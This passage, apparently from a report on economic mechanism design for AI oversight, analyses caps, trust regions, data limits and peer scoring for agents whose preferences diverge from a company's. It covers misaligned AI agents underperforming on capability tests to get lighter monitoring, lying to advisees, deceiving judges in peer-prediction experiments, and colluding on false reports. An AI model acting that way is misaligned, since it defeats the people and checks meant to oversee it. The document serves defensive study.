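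This second reply is weaker for a model whose goals include actions its users have not authorised. Astra's monitoring system checks the model's reasoning and actions, and automatically stops activity that looks unauthorised. The monitor works much like a prohibition on those actions, so such a model would benefit from a score that led to lighter monitoring.

The strength of the incentive also depends on how much a developer relies on the score. In August 2026, OpenAI increased its testing of Astra's safeguards when it could not rule out the Critical level. Anthropic relied on the score even less in November. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that the company judged its threshold for automated research to have been met based on expected future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. In its *Review of the "Risks from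 automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considered it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the early-warning threshold, but agreed that the catastrophic risks from those models were low.

A single model has little influence over a decision of that kind, so it gains little by failing a test. The resulting safeguards resemble the common cap, which applies whatever score an agent obtains. In the purchasing model, a common cap does not affect the weakest agents, because they cannot reach it. In practice, however, OpenAI expects Astra's safeguards to interrupt some legitimate work, including long-running tasks and tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. A developer that applied the same monitoring to every model would impose those interruptions on the users of models that really are too weak to need it.

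## Setting permissions when preferences cannot be certified

Capability tests don't help set caps if every agent can place an order of any size and reads the project files perfectly. The agents then differ only in bias, so they can all pass for one another, like the two expert purchasing agents. Bergemann and colleagues study this case in the quadratic setting and let the company permit any set of orders. The company might allow only three standard sizes, for example, or ban medium-sized orders. It can also offer a menu of such sets, from which the agent picks one by reporting its bias.

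### Why one cap does as well as any menu

Their Proposition 4 states that no menu does better than giving every agent the same cap,

k = 1 − √(mean bias² + variance of bias),

as long as no agent's bias is larger than this cap. The sum under the root is the average squared bias, so the formula matches the one for the common cap when bias rises with capability. What Proposition 4 adds is that more elaborate permissions would not help.

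The proof starts with any menu that keeps the agents honest and improves on it in four steps.

1. **Replace each set with a cap.** For each agent, find the cap that would cost it as much, on average, as the set it picks from the menu. The company's loss equals the agent's loss plus b² minus 2b times the average shortfall, which is how far the agent's orders fall below what it wants. For a given loss to the agent, the company therefore wants the largest possible shortfall. A cap provides it, because an agent under a cap never orders more than it wants.
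2. **Compare the caps.** A more biased agent could report a lower bias, so it must like its own set at least as much as the less biased agent's. It must also like that other set at least as much as the cap that replaced it, because the cost of a cap grows faster with bias than the cost of any other set that starts at the same level. The more biased agent's own replacement cap must therefore be at least as loose. So the replacement caps never fall as bias rises.
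3. **Find what the company wants.** Its preferred cap for an agent with bias b is 1 − b, or one half if that is higher. This never rises with bias.
4. **Pool the agents.** Because the two sets of caps move in opposite directions, at least one number lies between the replacement cap and the preferred cap for every agent. Making that number the cap for everybody moves each agent's cap towards the company's preferred one, or leaves it where it was. It also leaves the agents nothing to lie about.

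As an example of the first step, suppose the company bans orders between 0.5 and 0.9, and the agent's bias is 0.25. The agent rounds up to 0.9 as often as it rounds down to 0.5, so its average shortfall is zero. Under the ban, the agent loses 0.0053 on average and the company loses 0.068, more than the 0.0625 it would lose with no restrictions. Under a cap of 0.998, the agent loses the same amount, but the company loses only 0.052.

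For the fourth step, suppose one agent has a bias of 0.1 and a replacement cap of 0.7, and another has a bias of 0.4 and a replacement cap of 0.8. The company would prefer a cap of 0.9 for the first agent and 0.6 for the second. With either agent, any common cap from 0.7 to 0.8 is at least as good for the company as that agent's replacement cap.

Now suppose half the agents have a bias of 0.09 and half a bias of 0.53, so the mean bias is 0.31 and the standard deviation is 0.22. The best cap is 1 − √(0.0961 + 0.0484), or about 0.62. The table compares the company's losses under this cap with its losses under three alternatives.

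| Rule | Loss with bias 0.09 | Loss with bias 0.53 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restrictions | 0.008 | 0.281 | 0.145 |
| Cap of 0.62 for everybody | 0.023 | 0.093 | 0.058 |
| Fixed order of 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| Best cap for each agent, if the company knew its bias | 0.007 | 0.083 | 0.045 |

The cap makes the nearly unbiased agent less useful, but the company gains far more from restraining the agent with a bias of 0.53. If the company could identify that agent, it would make the decision itself and order 0.5 every time.

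### Lower bias and lower uncertainty

Bergemann and colleagues use *interpretability* to mean how certain the company is about an agent's bias, with lower variance meaning more certainty. They show in Proposition 5 that when biases are distributed symmetrically around the mean, lower average bias and lower uncertainty are substitutes in setting the cap but complements in value.

The mean and variance of the agent's bias are substitutes because the cap depends only on the squared mean plus the variance. A company certain that its agent has a bias of 0.38 would set the same cap of 0.62 as in the table above, but its loss would be 0.071 instead of 0.058.

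They are complements because improving either one makes improving the other more valuable. The next table gives the company's average loss under the best cap in four cases.

| | Standard deviation 0.2 | Standard deviation 0.1 | Saving from lower uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean bias 0.3 | 0.0568 | 0.0549 | 0.0018 |
| Mean bias 0.2 | 0.0436 | 0.0332 | 0.0104 |

When the mean bias is lower, the company sets a looser cap and leaves more decisions to the agent, so uncertainty about the agent matters more. Without a cap, the same reduction in uncertainty would save 0.03 at either mean.

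When agents are highly biased, more certainty about their bias can even raise the company's loss. If every agent has a bias of 0.4, the best cap is 0.6 and the company loses 0.075. If half have a bias of 0.25 and half 0.55, the mean is the same but the average loss is only 0.070. The company gains a lot from the less biased agents, while the cap limits the extra damage from the others. Extra variance raises the loss while the cap is more than twice the mean bias, and lowers it once the cap falls below that level. With a mean of 0.31, the loss starts to fall when the standard deviation passes about 0.22, as in the earlier example. With a mean above one third, extra variance always lowers the loss.

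A tool that revealed each agent's bias before the company set the cap would let the company set a different cap for each agent. In the first table, that would reduce the loss from 0.058 to 0.045. Such knowledge can't make the company worse off in this model, since the company could ignore it and keep the common cap. The comparison is therefore no reason to avoid finding out what an agent wants. It replaces two different agents with two identical ones with a bias in between, while the tool would leave the agents as they were.

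A cap can also change which training method a developer should choose. Bergemann and colleagues give an example in which further training lowers the mean bias from 0.36 to 0.26 but raises the standard deviation from 0 to 0.26. A developer that plans to leave the agent unrestricted should stop at a mean of about 0.31 and a standard deviation of 0.11. One that plans to use the best cap should continue to about 0.28 and 0.20, because the cap will limit the harm from the worst results.

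To set the cap, the company needs to know the average squared bias. If it believed that every agent in the first table had a bias of 0.1, it would set a cap of 0.9 and lose 0.081, hardly better than ordering 0.5 every time. The formula also relies on every agent wanting too much. A company that doubts its estimate of the average or this assumption may prefer a rule that assumes less about preferences.

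### Trusting advice only within a range

*Robust Trust* (Dworczak and Smolin, 2026) studies a person who makes a decision with advice from an AI system. With probability α, the system is aligned and reports its true estimate. Otherwise it can report anything, since the paper makes no assumption about what a misaligned system wants. The person chooses the rule that does best against the most damaging reports. The person must know both α and how often an honest system would report each estimate.

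The best rule uses a *trust region*, a set of reports that the person takes at face value. The person treats any report outside the region as if it were one on the boundary. On a yes-or-no question, the region is a range of probabilities, and the person replaces any report outside the range with the nearer endpoint.

Their main example is a doctor who must decide whether a patient needs more tests. The doctor has a private estimate of the probability that the patient is sick, and an AI system gives another based on an x-ray. Suppose all values of both estimates are equally likely, and the right decision is worth the same for sick and healthy patients. The lower end of the trust region is then one half if α is at most one half, and otherwise

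[√((1 − α)(1 + 2α)) − (1 − α)] / 2α.

The upper end is one minus this number.

| Probability that the system is aligned | Reports taken at face value |
|---|---|
| 0.5 or less | None: the doctor ignores the system |
| 0.75 | 0.36 to 0.64 |
| 0.9 | 0.24 to 0.76 |
| 0.99 | 0.08 to 0.92 |

In this example, the doctor orders tests when the two estimates add up to at least 1. If the doctor took a report of 0.95 at face value, it would lead to tests unless the doctor's own estimate were below 0.05. If α is 0.75, the doctor treats the report as 0.64 and orders tests only if the doctor's own estimate is at least 0.36.

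The doctor is right to treat reports above 0.64 as 0.64 because that is the average true estimate behind them. A misaligned system does the most damage by reporting a high probability when its true estimate is below one half. If it does this, about 68% of the reports above 0.64 come from an aligned system, whose estimates average 0.82, and the other 32% come from a misaligned one, whose true estimates average 0.25. The doctor would choose the same response after seeing the report, so the rule does not require the doctor to commit to it in advance.

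The same ranges apply to the purchasing agent if "aligned" means unbiased and the company prepares for the worst from any agent that is not aligned. With α at 0.9, the company would allow orders between 0.24 and 0.76. The cap of 0.62 has no floor, so a hostile agent could order nothing for every project that needs more than 0.31 and order 0.62 for all the others, for an average loss of 0.39. The range reduces the largest possible average loss to 0.28. But if the agents are the two in the first table, the average loss is 0.066 under the range and 0.058 under the cap. The range is therefore better unless the company has good evidence that its agents merely overspend.

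The probability α may be as hard to estimate as the average bias. But a company can use a deliberately low estimate, because if the true probability is higher, the rule's guaranteed result only improves.

The probability of alignment, α, above which advice can help the company depends on the decision. Suppose an adviser knows which of ten equally likely suppliers is best. A random guess is right 10% of the time, while following an adviser with α = 0.2 is right at least 20% of the time. With two suppliers, α must exceed one half for advice to help. Dworczak and Smolin prove that with N possible states, this threshold always lies between 1/N and one half, depending on what the adviser knows.

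If the company has only two actions to choose from and no information of its own, it should usually trust the adviser completely or not at all. Suppose approving every project would gain 3 from the good ones and lose 2 on the bad ones, for a net gain of 1. An aligned adviser would have the company approve only the good projects, and a hostile one would have it approve only the bad ones. Following the advice is therefore worth at least 3α − 2(1 − α), which exceeds 1 only when α is above 0.6.

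### Limiting an agent's data and its number of approvals

The designer in *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2026) assigns no probability to the AI system being aligned. The designer delegates many yes-or-no decisions, such as which patients to treat, and judges each policy by its best and worst cases. A more cautious designer puts a larger weight η on the worst case, in which the AI system is hostile and the data are as useful as possible for doing harm.

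The designer knows what share of each group would benefit from treatment, but not how the system's data relate to who would benefit. The designer can fix the share of each group that the system must treat, which is easier to check than individual decisions. The designer can also limit how well the data distinguish people who would benefit from those who would not.

In their example, treatment would help 4/9 of a group. A successful treatment is worth 1, a failed one −1 and no treatment 0. The designer puts a weight of 5/8 on the worst case.

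| Data given to the system | Share treated | Best case | Worst case | Weighted result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unrestricted | 4/9 | 4/9 | −4/9 | −1/9 |
| Restricted so that every identifiable subgroup has a success rate of at least 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | −1/18 | 1/36 |

With unrestricted data, a hostile system can treat only people whose treatment will fail. Under the restriction, at least a third of the people it treats must benefit, so the worst case is 1/6 × (1/3 − 2/3) = −1/18. The data could still identify some people who are certain to benefit, but they make up at most a sixth of the group, so the designer fixes the share of people treated at 1/6.

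A policy is on the *risk-reward frontier* if no alternative improves its best or worst case without worsening the other. With unrestricted data, each unit gained in the best case lowers the worst case by one unit. With the restricted data in the example, the best case gains three units for each unit lost in the worst, because the data limit only what the system can learn about failure. Fudenberg and Liang find that this is the right kind of limit for groups in which treatment usually fails. For groups in which it usually works, the designer should instead limit what the system can learn about success.

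A more cautious designer also delegates decisions about fewer groups, keeping those whose success rates are closest to one half. Suppose the rates are 4/9 for patients under 40, 7/10 for those aged 40 to 75 and 1/10 for older patients. As the designer puts more weight on the worst case, it stops delegating decisions about the oldest group first, then the middle group and finally the youngest. Treating none of the oldest patients is already right nine times out of ten, so an aligned system could improve little on that rule.

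A company that wants an agent to approve or reject many similar purchase requests could fix the share of requests the agent approves in each category, without assuming anything about the agent's preferences. A spending cap suits decisions about amounts, where the size of the error matters.

The protection lowers the best case in the example from 4/9 to 1/6. It also works only if the limit on the data holds. Fudenberg and Liang assume the designer can select or construct data with any desired limit. But they justify their controls partly by AI systems' ability to find patterns that the designer cannot verify, and that ability also makes it hard to be sure what a system can infer from a given set of files.

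### Rewarding results when the agent's actions are unknown

All these rules assume that the company knows which decisions it is delegating, but an agent may find actions that nobody anticipated. Bergemann and colleagues relate their treatment of unknown actions to Carroll's *Robustness and Linear Contracts* (2015). A linear contract pays the agent a fixed share of the result, and a short calculation shows its appeal.

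Suppose the company knows only that the agent can negotiate with suppliers, which saves 100 on average and takes effort equivalent to 25. The company offers the agent half of whatever it saves. Negotiating would give the agent 50 − 25 = 25, so it will switch to an unknown method only if that method gives it at least 25 after subtracting its effort. Effort can't be negative, so the agent's share of the savings must be at least 25, and the total savings must be at least 50. The company therefore keeps at least 25, whatever else the agent can do. A fixed bonus of 50 for any saving would not protect the company in this way, because an agent that found an effortless way to save 1 would collect the bonus and leave the company 49 worse off.

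By the same reasoning, a share s guarantees savings of at least 100 − 25/s. An employer has to weigh this guarantee against the money it gives away, and in this example the best share is one half. If rewards cost the company nothing, as Bergemann and colleagues assume for AI agents, it can make s as large as it likes. For example, a reward of 10 for each unit saved guarantees savings of at least 97.5.

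An agent with aims of its own might get a private benefit from using an unknown method. If that benefit could be as large as 20, the guarantee would fall to 100 − 45/s, which a large reward could still bring close to 100. If the benefit had no limit, there would be no guarantee.

A linear reward is therefore preferable to a cap when the company can measure results but cannot list the agent's possible actions. It does not help in deciding how much capacity to order for a project if the company never learns whether the order was right. The agent must also be unable to manipulate the measure of savings, because falsifying the accounts could be one of the actions the company failed to list, and a large reward would make it more attractive.

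## Peer scoring and the Crémer–McLean benchmark

A company that uses several agents can check each agent's report against the others'. If two purchasing agents come from the same developer, each has reason to think the other's bias is similar to its own. The company can use this by adding a *peer score*, which rewards each report according to how well it predicts the other agents' reports. An agent that lies about its bias then also makes a worse prediction, so it expects a lower reward.

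The idea comes from auctions. *Optimal Selling Strategies under Uncertainty for a Discriminating Monopolist* (Cremer and McLean, 1985) gave conditions under which a seller can take the whole surplus, or everything the object is worth to the buyer who gets it. Cremer and McLean (1988) found that this depends on whether the seller can construct suitable lotteries, which in practice are side bets on what the other bidders will report.

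### A side bet on the rival's bid

Suppose two bidders each value an object at 1 or 2, with equal probability, and each thinks the other has the same value with probability 0.8. The higher bidder wins and pays its own bid, and a coin toss settles ties.

An honest bidder pays what the object is worth to it, so it makes no profit. A high bidder that bids 1 wins only if the rival also bids 1 and it wins the coin toss, which has probability 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. It then makes a profit of 1, so lying gains it 0.1 on average. A low bidder has no reason to lie, since it would pay 2 for something worth 1.

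The seller could make high bidders honest by charging them about 1.83 instead of 2. That would give an honest high bidder an average profit of 0.1, as much as it could get by lying. The seller would then earn 1.5 on average from an object worth 1.6 on average to whoever wins it.

A side bet gets the seller the rest. Anyone who bids 1 receives k if the rival also bids 1, and pays 4k if the rival bids 2. On average, the bet is worth

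- 0.8k − 0.2 × 4k = 0 to an honest low bidder;
- 0.2k − 0.8 × 4k = −3k to a high bidder that lies.

The bet is fair for the honest bidder and costs the liar 3k on average, so k = 1/30 is enough to cancel the gain of 0.1. The seller now earns the full 1.6. A low bidder sometimes pays about 0.13 and gets nothing, but it breaks even on average, so it is still willing to take part.

The bets have to grow as the bidders' beliefs become more alike. If each bidder believed its rival had the same value with probability 0.51, the low bidder would need a bet that could win about 6 or lose about 6.25, although the object is never worth more than 2. At 0.5, both kinds of bidder would hold the same beliefs, so no bet could distinguish them.

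### Which beliefs make the bets possible

Lopomo, Rigotti and Shannon (2018), in *Uncertainty and Robustness of Surplus Extraction*, give a general definition. Let v(t) be the profit that type t would otherwise keep, π(t) its beliefs about what the others will report, and c(t) the list of payments in the bet meant for it. The seller achieves *full extraction* if, for every type t and every other type s,

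- π(t)·c(t) = v(t);
- π(t)·c(s) ≥ v(t).

The dot stands for the expected payment, which is the sum of each payment times its probability. The first condition gives an honest agent an expected net gain of zero. The second ensures that the agent cannot do better by choosing another type's bet, so honesty is optimal.

Crémer and McLean's condition is *convex independence*, which means that no type's beliefs are a weighted average of the other types' beliefs. When it holds, the seller can find a bet for each type that breaks even on average for that type and loses money on average for all the others. The seller then scales up the bet until the average loss outweighs anything a buyer could gain by lying.

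The condition fails, for example, if there are three types, which think the rival will bid low with probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. The middle type's beliefs are the average of the other two, so any bet's expected cost to the middle type is the average of its expected costs to the outer types. A bet that is fair for the middle type therefore cannot lose money on average for both outer types. If only the outer types have profits to lose, at least one can keep its profit by posing as the middle type.

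So far, honesty is a bidder's best choice only if the other bidder is honest. A seller may prefer an auction in which honesty is a *dominant strategy*, meaning it is best whatever the others report. One such auction charges the winner the rival's bid instead of its own. It leaves high bidders an average profit of 0.2 in the example and low bidders nothing. The seller can recover that profit with a charge that depends only on the rival's bid, which a bidder cannot change by lying. If z(1) and z(2) are the charges when the rival bids 1 and 2, the seller needs

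0.8 z(1) + 0.2 z(2) = 0

0.2 z(1) + 0.8 z(2) = 0.2.

The solution is z(1) = −1/15 and z(2) = 4/15. Each bidder receives about 0.07 when the rival bids low and pays about 0.27 when the rival bids high. The seller again earns 1.6.

Each type gives one equation. A solution exists for every list of profits only if the table of beliefs, with one row per type, has *full rank*, meaning that no row is a combination of the others, even with negative weights. This condition is stricter than convex independence. *Information Revelation in Constant-Sum Games* (2024) gives an example with four types, each of which thinks a different opponent signal is most likely. Convex independence holds, but the sum of the table's first and third rows equals the sum of its second and fourth, so the rank condition fails.

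When the rank condition holds, a seller loses little by requiring dominant strategies. Alexey Kushnir shows that for any mechanism in which honesty is best when others are honest, there is another that makes honesty a dominant strategy and gives every agent the same expected payoff.

*Detectability, Duality, and Surplus Extraction* (2019) reports that McAfee and Reny extended the analysis in 1992 to infinitely many types, where the seller can come as close as it likes to extracting all the surplus.

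If there are at least as many possible reports to bet on as there are types, almost any set of beliefs satisfies convex independence. These results then imply that private information would usually be worthless to the people who have it, and that sellers would usually offer complicated bets. Lopomo and colleagues call both predictions unrealistic, and list risk aversion, limited budgets and collusion among the reasons economists have found for the gap between theory and practice.

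### Scoring a reported type

Bergemann and colleagues adapt the idea to agents that act. They replace the seller's bets with a *quadratic score*. Suppose an agent assigns probability q(x) to each possible report x by the others. If the others then report x, its score is

2q(x) − Σq²,

where the sum runs over all possible reports. If the agent's true beliefs are p, it expects a score of

2Σpq − Σq² = Σp² − Σ(p − q)².

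The agent cannot affect Σp², so it does best by setting q equal to p. Any other choice lowers its expected score by the squared distance between p and q.

A score that makes honesty the only best choice is called *proper*, and many natural scores are not proper. For example, if the company paid an agent the probability it had assigned to what happened, an agent that thought the other would report "biased" with probability 0.8 would expect 0.68 from reporting that belief and 0.8 from claiming to be certain. Under the quadratic score, it would expect 0.68 from honesty and 0.6 from claiming certainty.

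In the mechanism, the agent reports its type but no probabilities, and the company looks up what an agent of that type believes about the others. The company must therefore know the beliefs of every type on its list, which is a demanding assumption.

Write β_i[t̂_i] for the beliefs of the type that agent i reports, and t̂_{−i} for the other agents' reports. Agent i's reward is

r_i = Λ(2β_i[t̂_i](t̂_{−i}) − ‖β_i[t̂_i]‖²) − u_i[t̂_i](a, θ).

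The first term is the quadratic score, multiplied by a scale Λ that the company chooses. The second term subtracts what the reported type would get from the outcome itself, so an honest agent no longer cares what it is told to do. The company also prohibits every combination of actions that its planned rule would never produce given the state and the reports, and rejects any report that is not on its list.

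### Proposition 7 and its proof

Bergemann and colleagues require only that any two types of the same agent have different beliefs about the other agents. By Proposition 7, if there are at least two agents and finitely many types, a large enough Λ makes honesty and obedience an equilibrium under any feasible rule. The proof assumes the other agents are honest and obedient, and compares what one agent can lose and gain by lying.

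1. An agent that reports honestly gets Λ times its score, because the second term cancels its own payoff. It cannot gain by disobeying, since every permitted action gives it the same total and every other action is prohibited.
2. A false report lowers the agent's expected score by the squared distance between its true beliefs and those of the type it claims to be. Let δ be the smallest such distance for any agent and any pair of types. All the beliefs differ and the list is finite, so δ is positive. Any lie therefore costs at least Λδ.
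3. After a false report, the second term cancels the wrong payoff. The agent is left with the difference between its own payoff and that of the type it claims to be. Let M be the largest such difference over all permitted actions. No lie can gain more than M, even if the agent goes on to disobey.
4. The net gain from lying is at most M − Λδ, which is zero or less if Λ ≥ M/δ.

The proof holds even if every agent can claim to be any type, so the company needs no certificates. In the single-agent case, certificates helped by removing some of the lies from a cycle. Here, the company penalizes every lie and can make the penalty as large as it likes.

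The rewards require more information than in the single-agent case. Both the prohibitions and the cancelling term can depend on the state, so the company may have to find out what each project needed before it pays the agents. An obedient agent may also be indifferent between obeying and disobeying. For example, if the agent sometimes misreads the project files and the company therefore has to permit both a small and a large order for the same project, an honest agent gets the same total from either order and has no positive reason to use what it has read.

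### A two-type example

In Bergemann and colleagues' example, the state is 0 or 1 with equal probability. If it is 1, both agents have type H. If it is 0, one agent has type H and the other type L, with either arrangement equally likely. The human wants both agents to choose the action that matches the state, but each agent always prefers action 1. Left alone, both would always choose 1 and be right half the time.

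An agent of type H thinks the other has type H with probability 2/3. An agent of type L is certain that the other has type H. These beliefs produce the following scores.

| Agent's report | Score if the other reports H | Score if the other reports L |
|---|---|---|
| H | 7/9 | 1/9 |
| L | 1 | −1 |

A type-H agent expects 2/3 × 7/9 + 1/3 × 1/9 = 5/9 from telling the truth and 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3 from lying. A type-L agent expects 1 from telling the truth and 7/9 from lying. Either type loses 2/9 by lying, so the company gets honest reports. It tells both agents to choose 1 when both report H and 0 otherwise, and prohibits everything else, so the agents match the state every time.

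This case is easy because both types have the same preferences. Once the company has cancelled the agents' preference for action 1, they have nothing to gain by lying, so M is zero. The score only has to make honesty strictly better than lying, and any positive Λ does that.

The two purchasing agents with a bias of 0 or 2 are harder to keep honest. Without certificates, no premium worked for both, and the biased one gained 3.5 by lying. Suppose the company employs two such agents, and each thinks the other has the same bias with probability 0.8. The company can keep the original schedules, which already make an honest agent obey, and replace the premium with a peer score.

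An honest agent of either type expects a score of 0.68, and a lying agent expects −0.04. The difference is 0.72, so scaling the scores by 3.5/0.72, or about 4.9, removes the gain from lying. The company does not have to observe what the projects needed, and both agents have a positive reason to place the right orders.

The score only determines which report the agent makes. It would not help with the agent that wants the opposite of what each project needs, because that agent disobeys even after reporting honestly.

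### Why different beliefs are enough

The three types in the earlier example assign probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. These beliefs violate convex independence, so a seller cannot always take all the types' profits. But the beliefs all differ, so Proposition 7 applies, and the quadratic score makes each type prefer to tell the truth.

| True belief | Reports 0.2 | Reports 0.5 | Reports 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
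| 0.2 | 0.68 | 0.50 | −0.04 |
| 0.5 | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| 0.8 | −0.04 | 0.50 | 0.68 |

The outer types get 0.18 more from honesty than the middle type does, which is a cost to a seller who pays in money. An entry fee of 0.50 would leave the outer types with 0.18, and a higher fee would make the middle type stay away. An extra fee for reporting 0.2 or 0.8, large enough to take the remaining 0.18, would leave the outer types with no reason to prefer the truth to reporting 0.5. Multiplying the score by Λ also multiplies the outer types' advantage by Λ.

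A company that rewards AI agents in the way Bergemann and colleagues assume has neither problem. It doesn't matter if some types end up with more than others, because the agents cannot refuse to take part and the company gives up nothing by rewarding them. The company only needs each type to expect a higher reward from honesty than from lying, and any difference in beliefs between types can achieve this.

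In mechanisms for people, the payments must often also balance, with no outside money coming in. *Individually Rational, Balanced-Budget Bayesian Mechanisms and the Informed Principal Problem* (Kosenok and Severinov, 2002) studies groups that face this restriction and whose members can decline to take part. Such a group can enforce every decision rule that produces a surplus on average only if it meets Cremer and McLean's condition and a further one, which Kosenok and Severinov call identifiability.

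### Peer prediction with language models

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, tested peer scores on language models. They wanted to judge answers to questions that the evaluator cannot answer. Several *participants* answer the same question, and an *expert*, which can be a much weaker model, estimates how likely participant B was to write the answer it did. The expert does this once without seeing participant A's answer and once after seeing it. A's score is

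log P(B's answer | A's answer) − log P(B's answer).

The scheme averages this over every choice of B and every expert. A scores well if its answer makes the others' answers easier to predict.

In slides about the paper, Qiu and colleagues explain the intuition with a puzzle that asks how many full turns a circle of radius 1 makes when it rolls once around a circle of radius 3. The correct answer is 4, though 3 seems obvious. Somebody who knows the answer is 4 can guess that many people will say 3, but somebody who thinks it is 3 has no reason to expect anyone to say 4. Better-informed participants should therefore be more useful for predicting the others' answers.

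If all the models share beliefs about how answers are related, A's expected score equals the *mutual information* between the two answers, which measures how much one reveals about the other. A participant cannot add information by distorting its answer, so honesty is an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives any participant a higher expected score. Qiu and colleagues also prove that when models have different beliefs, no agent can gain more than a small amount by lying, provided there are enough participants and experts drawn from the same population.

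For their training experiment, Qiu and colleagues used four copies of Llama-3.1-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, and instructed one of them to deceive. The expert was SmolLM-135M, about a sixtieth of the size. The models answered 37,079 questions in 85 subjects, including mathematics, medicine and law, and the scoring did not use the correct answers. The researchers first made a model less truthful by training it on 50,000 deceptive answers. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers to favour the answer in each pair with the higher peer score. This restored most of the accuracy the model had lost. Training on marks out of ten from a judge model worked less well, even when the judge had 7 billion parameters.

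Qiu and colleagues also tested whether peer scores could distinguish honest from deceptive versions of the same model. The scores distinguished them better as the participants became larger relative to the expert, and still worked when the participants were over 100 times the expert's size. Judge models did worse than random guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a weak expert relies more on the answer it sees because it cannot solve the problem itself, so a misleading answer worsens its prediction more and lowers the liar's score further. They found the same trend with a model that had learned, through ordinary training on human feedback, to mislead people.

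Individual comparisons were less regular. An expert with 360 million parameters gave the honest version of a 3-billion-parameter model the higher score on 80% of questions, but did so on only 54% when scoring copies of itself. A 3-billion-parameter expert gave the honest version of a 7-billion-parameter model from the same family the higher score on only 44% of questions, below the 50% expected by chance.

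The expert's size mattered even more for identifying correct answers. The table gives the correlation between each method's scores and whether answers were correct, for participants with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters.

| Parameters in the expert or judge | Peer prediction | Judge model |
|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 360 million | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
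| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

With the largest expert, wrong answers tended to get higher peer scores. The correlations between peer scores and correctness are all low, partly because an answer can only be right or wrong. When Qiu and colleagues averaged results by subject, the correlation for peer prediction was 0.50 overall and about 0.80 in mathematics, but 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. They recommend testing several models on questions with known answers to choose the expert. A company would have to do this separately for each kind of work, and purchasing may resemble general knowledge more than mathematics.

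The results also depended on how many participants were deceptive. With four participants and a 7-billion-parameter expert, the scores favoured deception when two or more participants were deceptive. With the 360-million-parameter expert, the scores still favoured honesty when two were deceptive, but were mixed when three were.

The scheme and Proposition 7 get their probabilities from different sources. Bergemann and colleagues assume the company knows what each type believes about the others, which lets them avoid assuming that the agents share a common set of beliefs. Qiu and colleagues need no such knowledge because the expert supplies the probabilities, but the accuracy of those probabilities depends on the expert. Their scheme also rewards truthful answers to questions, whereas the mechanism of Proposition 7 elicits an agent's capabilities and preferences and then controls what it does.

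The experiments also test the incentives under easier conditions than the theorem allows for. Participants in the detection tests were not trying to raise their scores, so the results show that the score can pick out deceptive answers, but not that it would make a strategic agent give them up. The training experiment comes closer to showing this, because it pushed the model towards answers with higher scores. But most of the deceptive models lied because Qiu and colleagues had told them to. They had no private gain from lying that the score had to outweigh, so the theorem's M was zero for them. A purchasing agent that wants to overspend would be a harder test.

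## Limits of peer scoring, and rewards that assume less

According to Proposition 7, a company can implement any feasible rule at no cost. Cremer and McLean proved a similar result for sellers in auctions, but economists have since found many reasons why it rarely works in practice. Most of these reasons also apply to AI agents, though some are weaker because rewards are free.

### Bounded rewards and risk aversion

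The proof of Proposition 7 needs a scale Λ of M/δ, where M is the most an agent can gain by lying and δ is the smallest squared distance between two types' beliefs. Suppose one type thinks the other agent will report "biased" with probability 0.50, and another type thinks the probability is 0.51. Their beliefs differ by 0.01 on the probability of "biased" and by 0.01 on the probability of the other report, so δ is 2 × 0.01² = 0.0002. If M is 1, Λ must reach 5,000.

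To deter a lie worth 1, a bet at that scale gives an agent that reports the second type 200 more when the other agent reports "biased" than when it doesn't. A better-designed bet could keep every reward within about 50 of zero, but no bet could keep them all closer than that if each type would gain 1 by posing as the other. If the training system limits rewards to between −1 and 1, the company can deter only lies worth up to about 0.02.

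Sellers have the same difficulty with money. *Extraction of the surplus in standard auctions* (2003) reports that Robert (1991), in *Continuity in auction design*, showed that full extraction of the surplus fails if bidders are risk-averse or have limited liability (a cap on their losses).

The best reply to limited liability is to find a more informative signal. *Contractual Design with Correlated Information under Limited Liability* (Demougin and Garvie, 1991) studies a principal that can use a signal correlated with the agent's type. It finds that if payments to the agent cannot be negative, the principal can still get the ideal result, provided the signal responds strongly enough to type. But if the agent's profit can never be negative, that constraint always binds, however good the signal is. For AI agents, only the size of the rewards matters, so better signals help a lot. With beliefs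 of 0.8 and 0.2 instead of 0.50 and 0.51, Λ falls from 5,000 to about 1.4.

Risk aversion matters less when a company gives up nothing by rewarding its agents. A seller has to compensate risk-averse bidders for taking a volatile bet, which uses up the profit the bet was meant to recover. The company can instead enlarge the rewards, as long as it knows how its agents respond to them. If the response levels off as rewards grow, the effect is the same as a limit on rewards.

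### Agents that settle on a false report

Under Proposition 7, honesty is an equilibrium, but there may be others. The two purchasing agents each have a bias of 0 or 2, and each thinks the other has the same bias with probability 0.8. The peer score is 0.92 if their reports match and −0.28 if they differ. The table shows the agents' payoffs from their orders plus the peer score multiplied by about 4.9, the scale that makes honesty an equilibrium.

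| Reports | Unbiased agent's payoff | Biased agent's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both agents are honest | 3.3 | −2.7 |
| Both always report "0" | 4.5 | 2.0 |
| The other always reports "0", this one reports "2" | −1.9 | −7.4 |

Always reporting "0" is therefore an equilibrium too, and both types prefer it to honesty. The company then gives every agent the rewards meant for unbiased agents, and biased agents get half their orders wrong. A larger Λ makes this equilibrium more attractive because it increases the reward for matching.

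Whitmeyer's method of using payments to remove unwanted equilibria does not help here, because it requires independent types. If types are independent and the agents share the same beliefs, every type expects the same reports from the others, so peer scores cannot distinguish the types.

Other false reports are stable only if the agents can hold each other to them. In the two-type example from Bergemann and colleagues, two agents that always report H get 7Λ/9 each, more than the average of 2Λ/3 they would get by reporting honestly. But an agent that expects the other to report H can get Λ by reporting L, so each has a reason to break the agreement.

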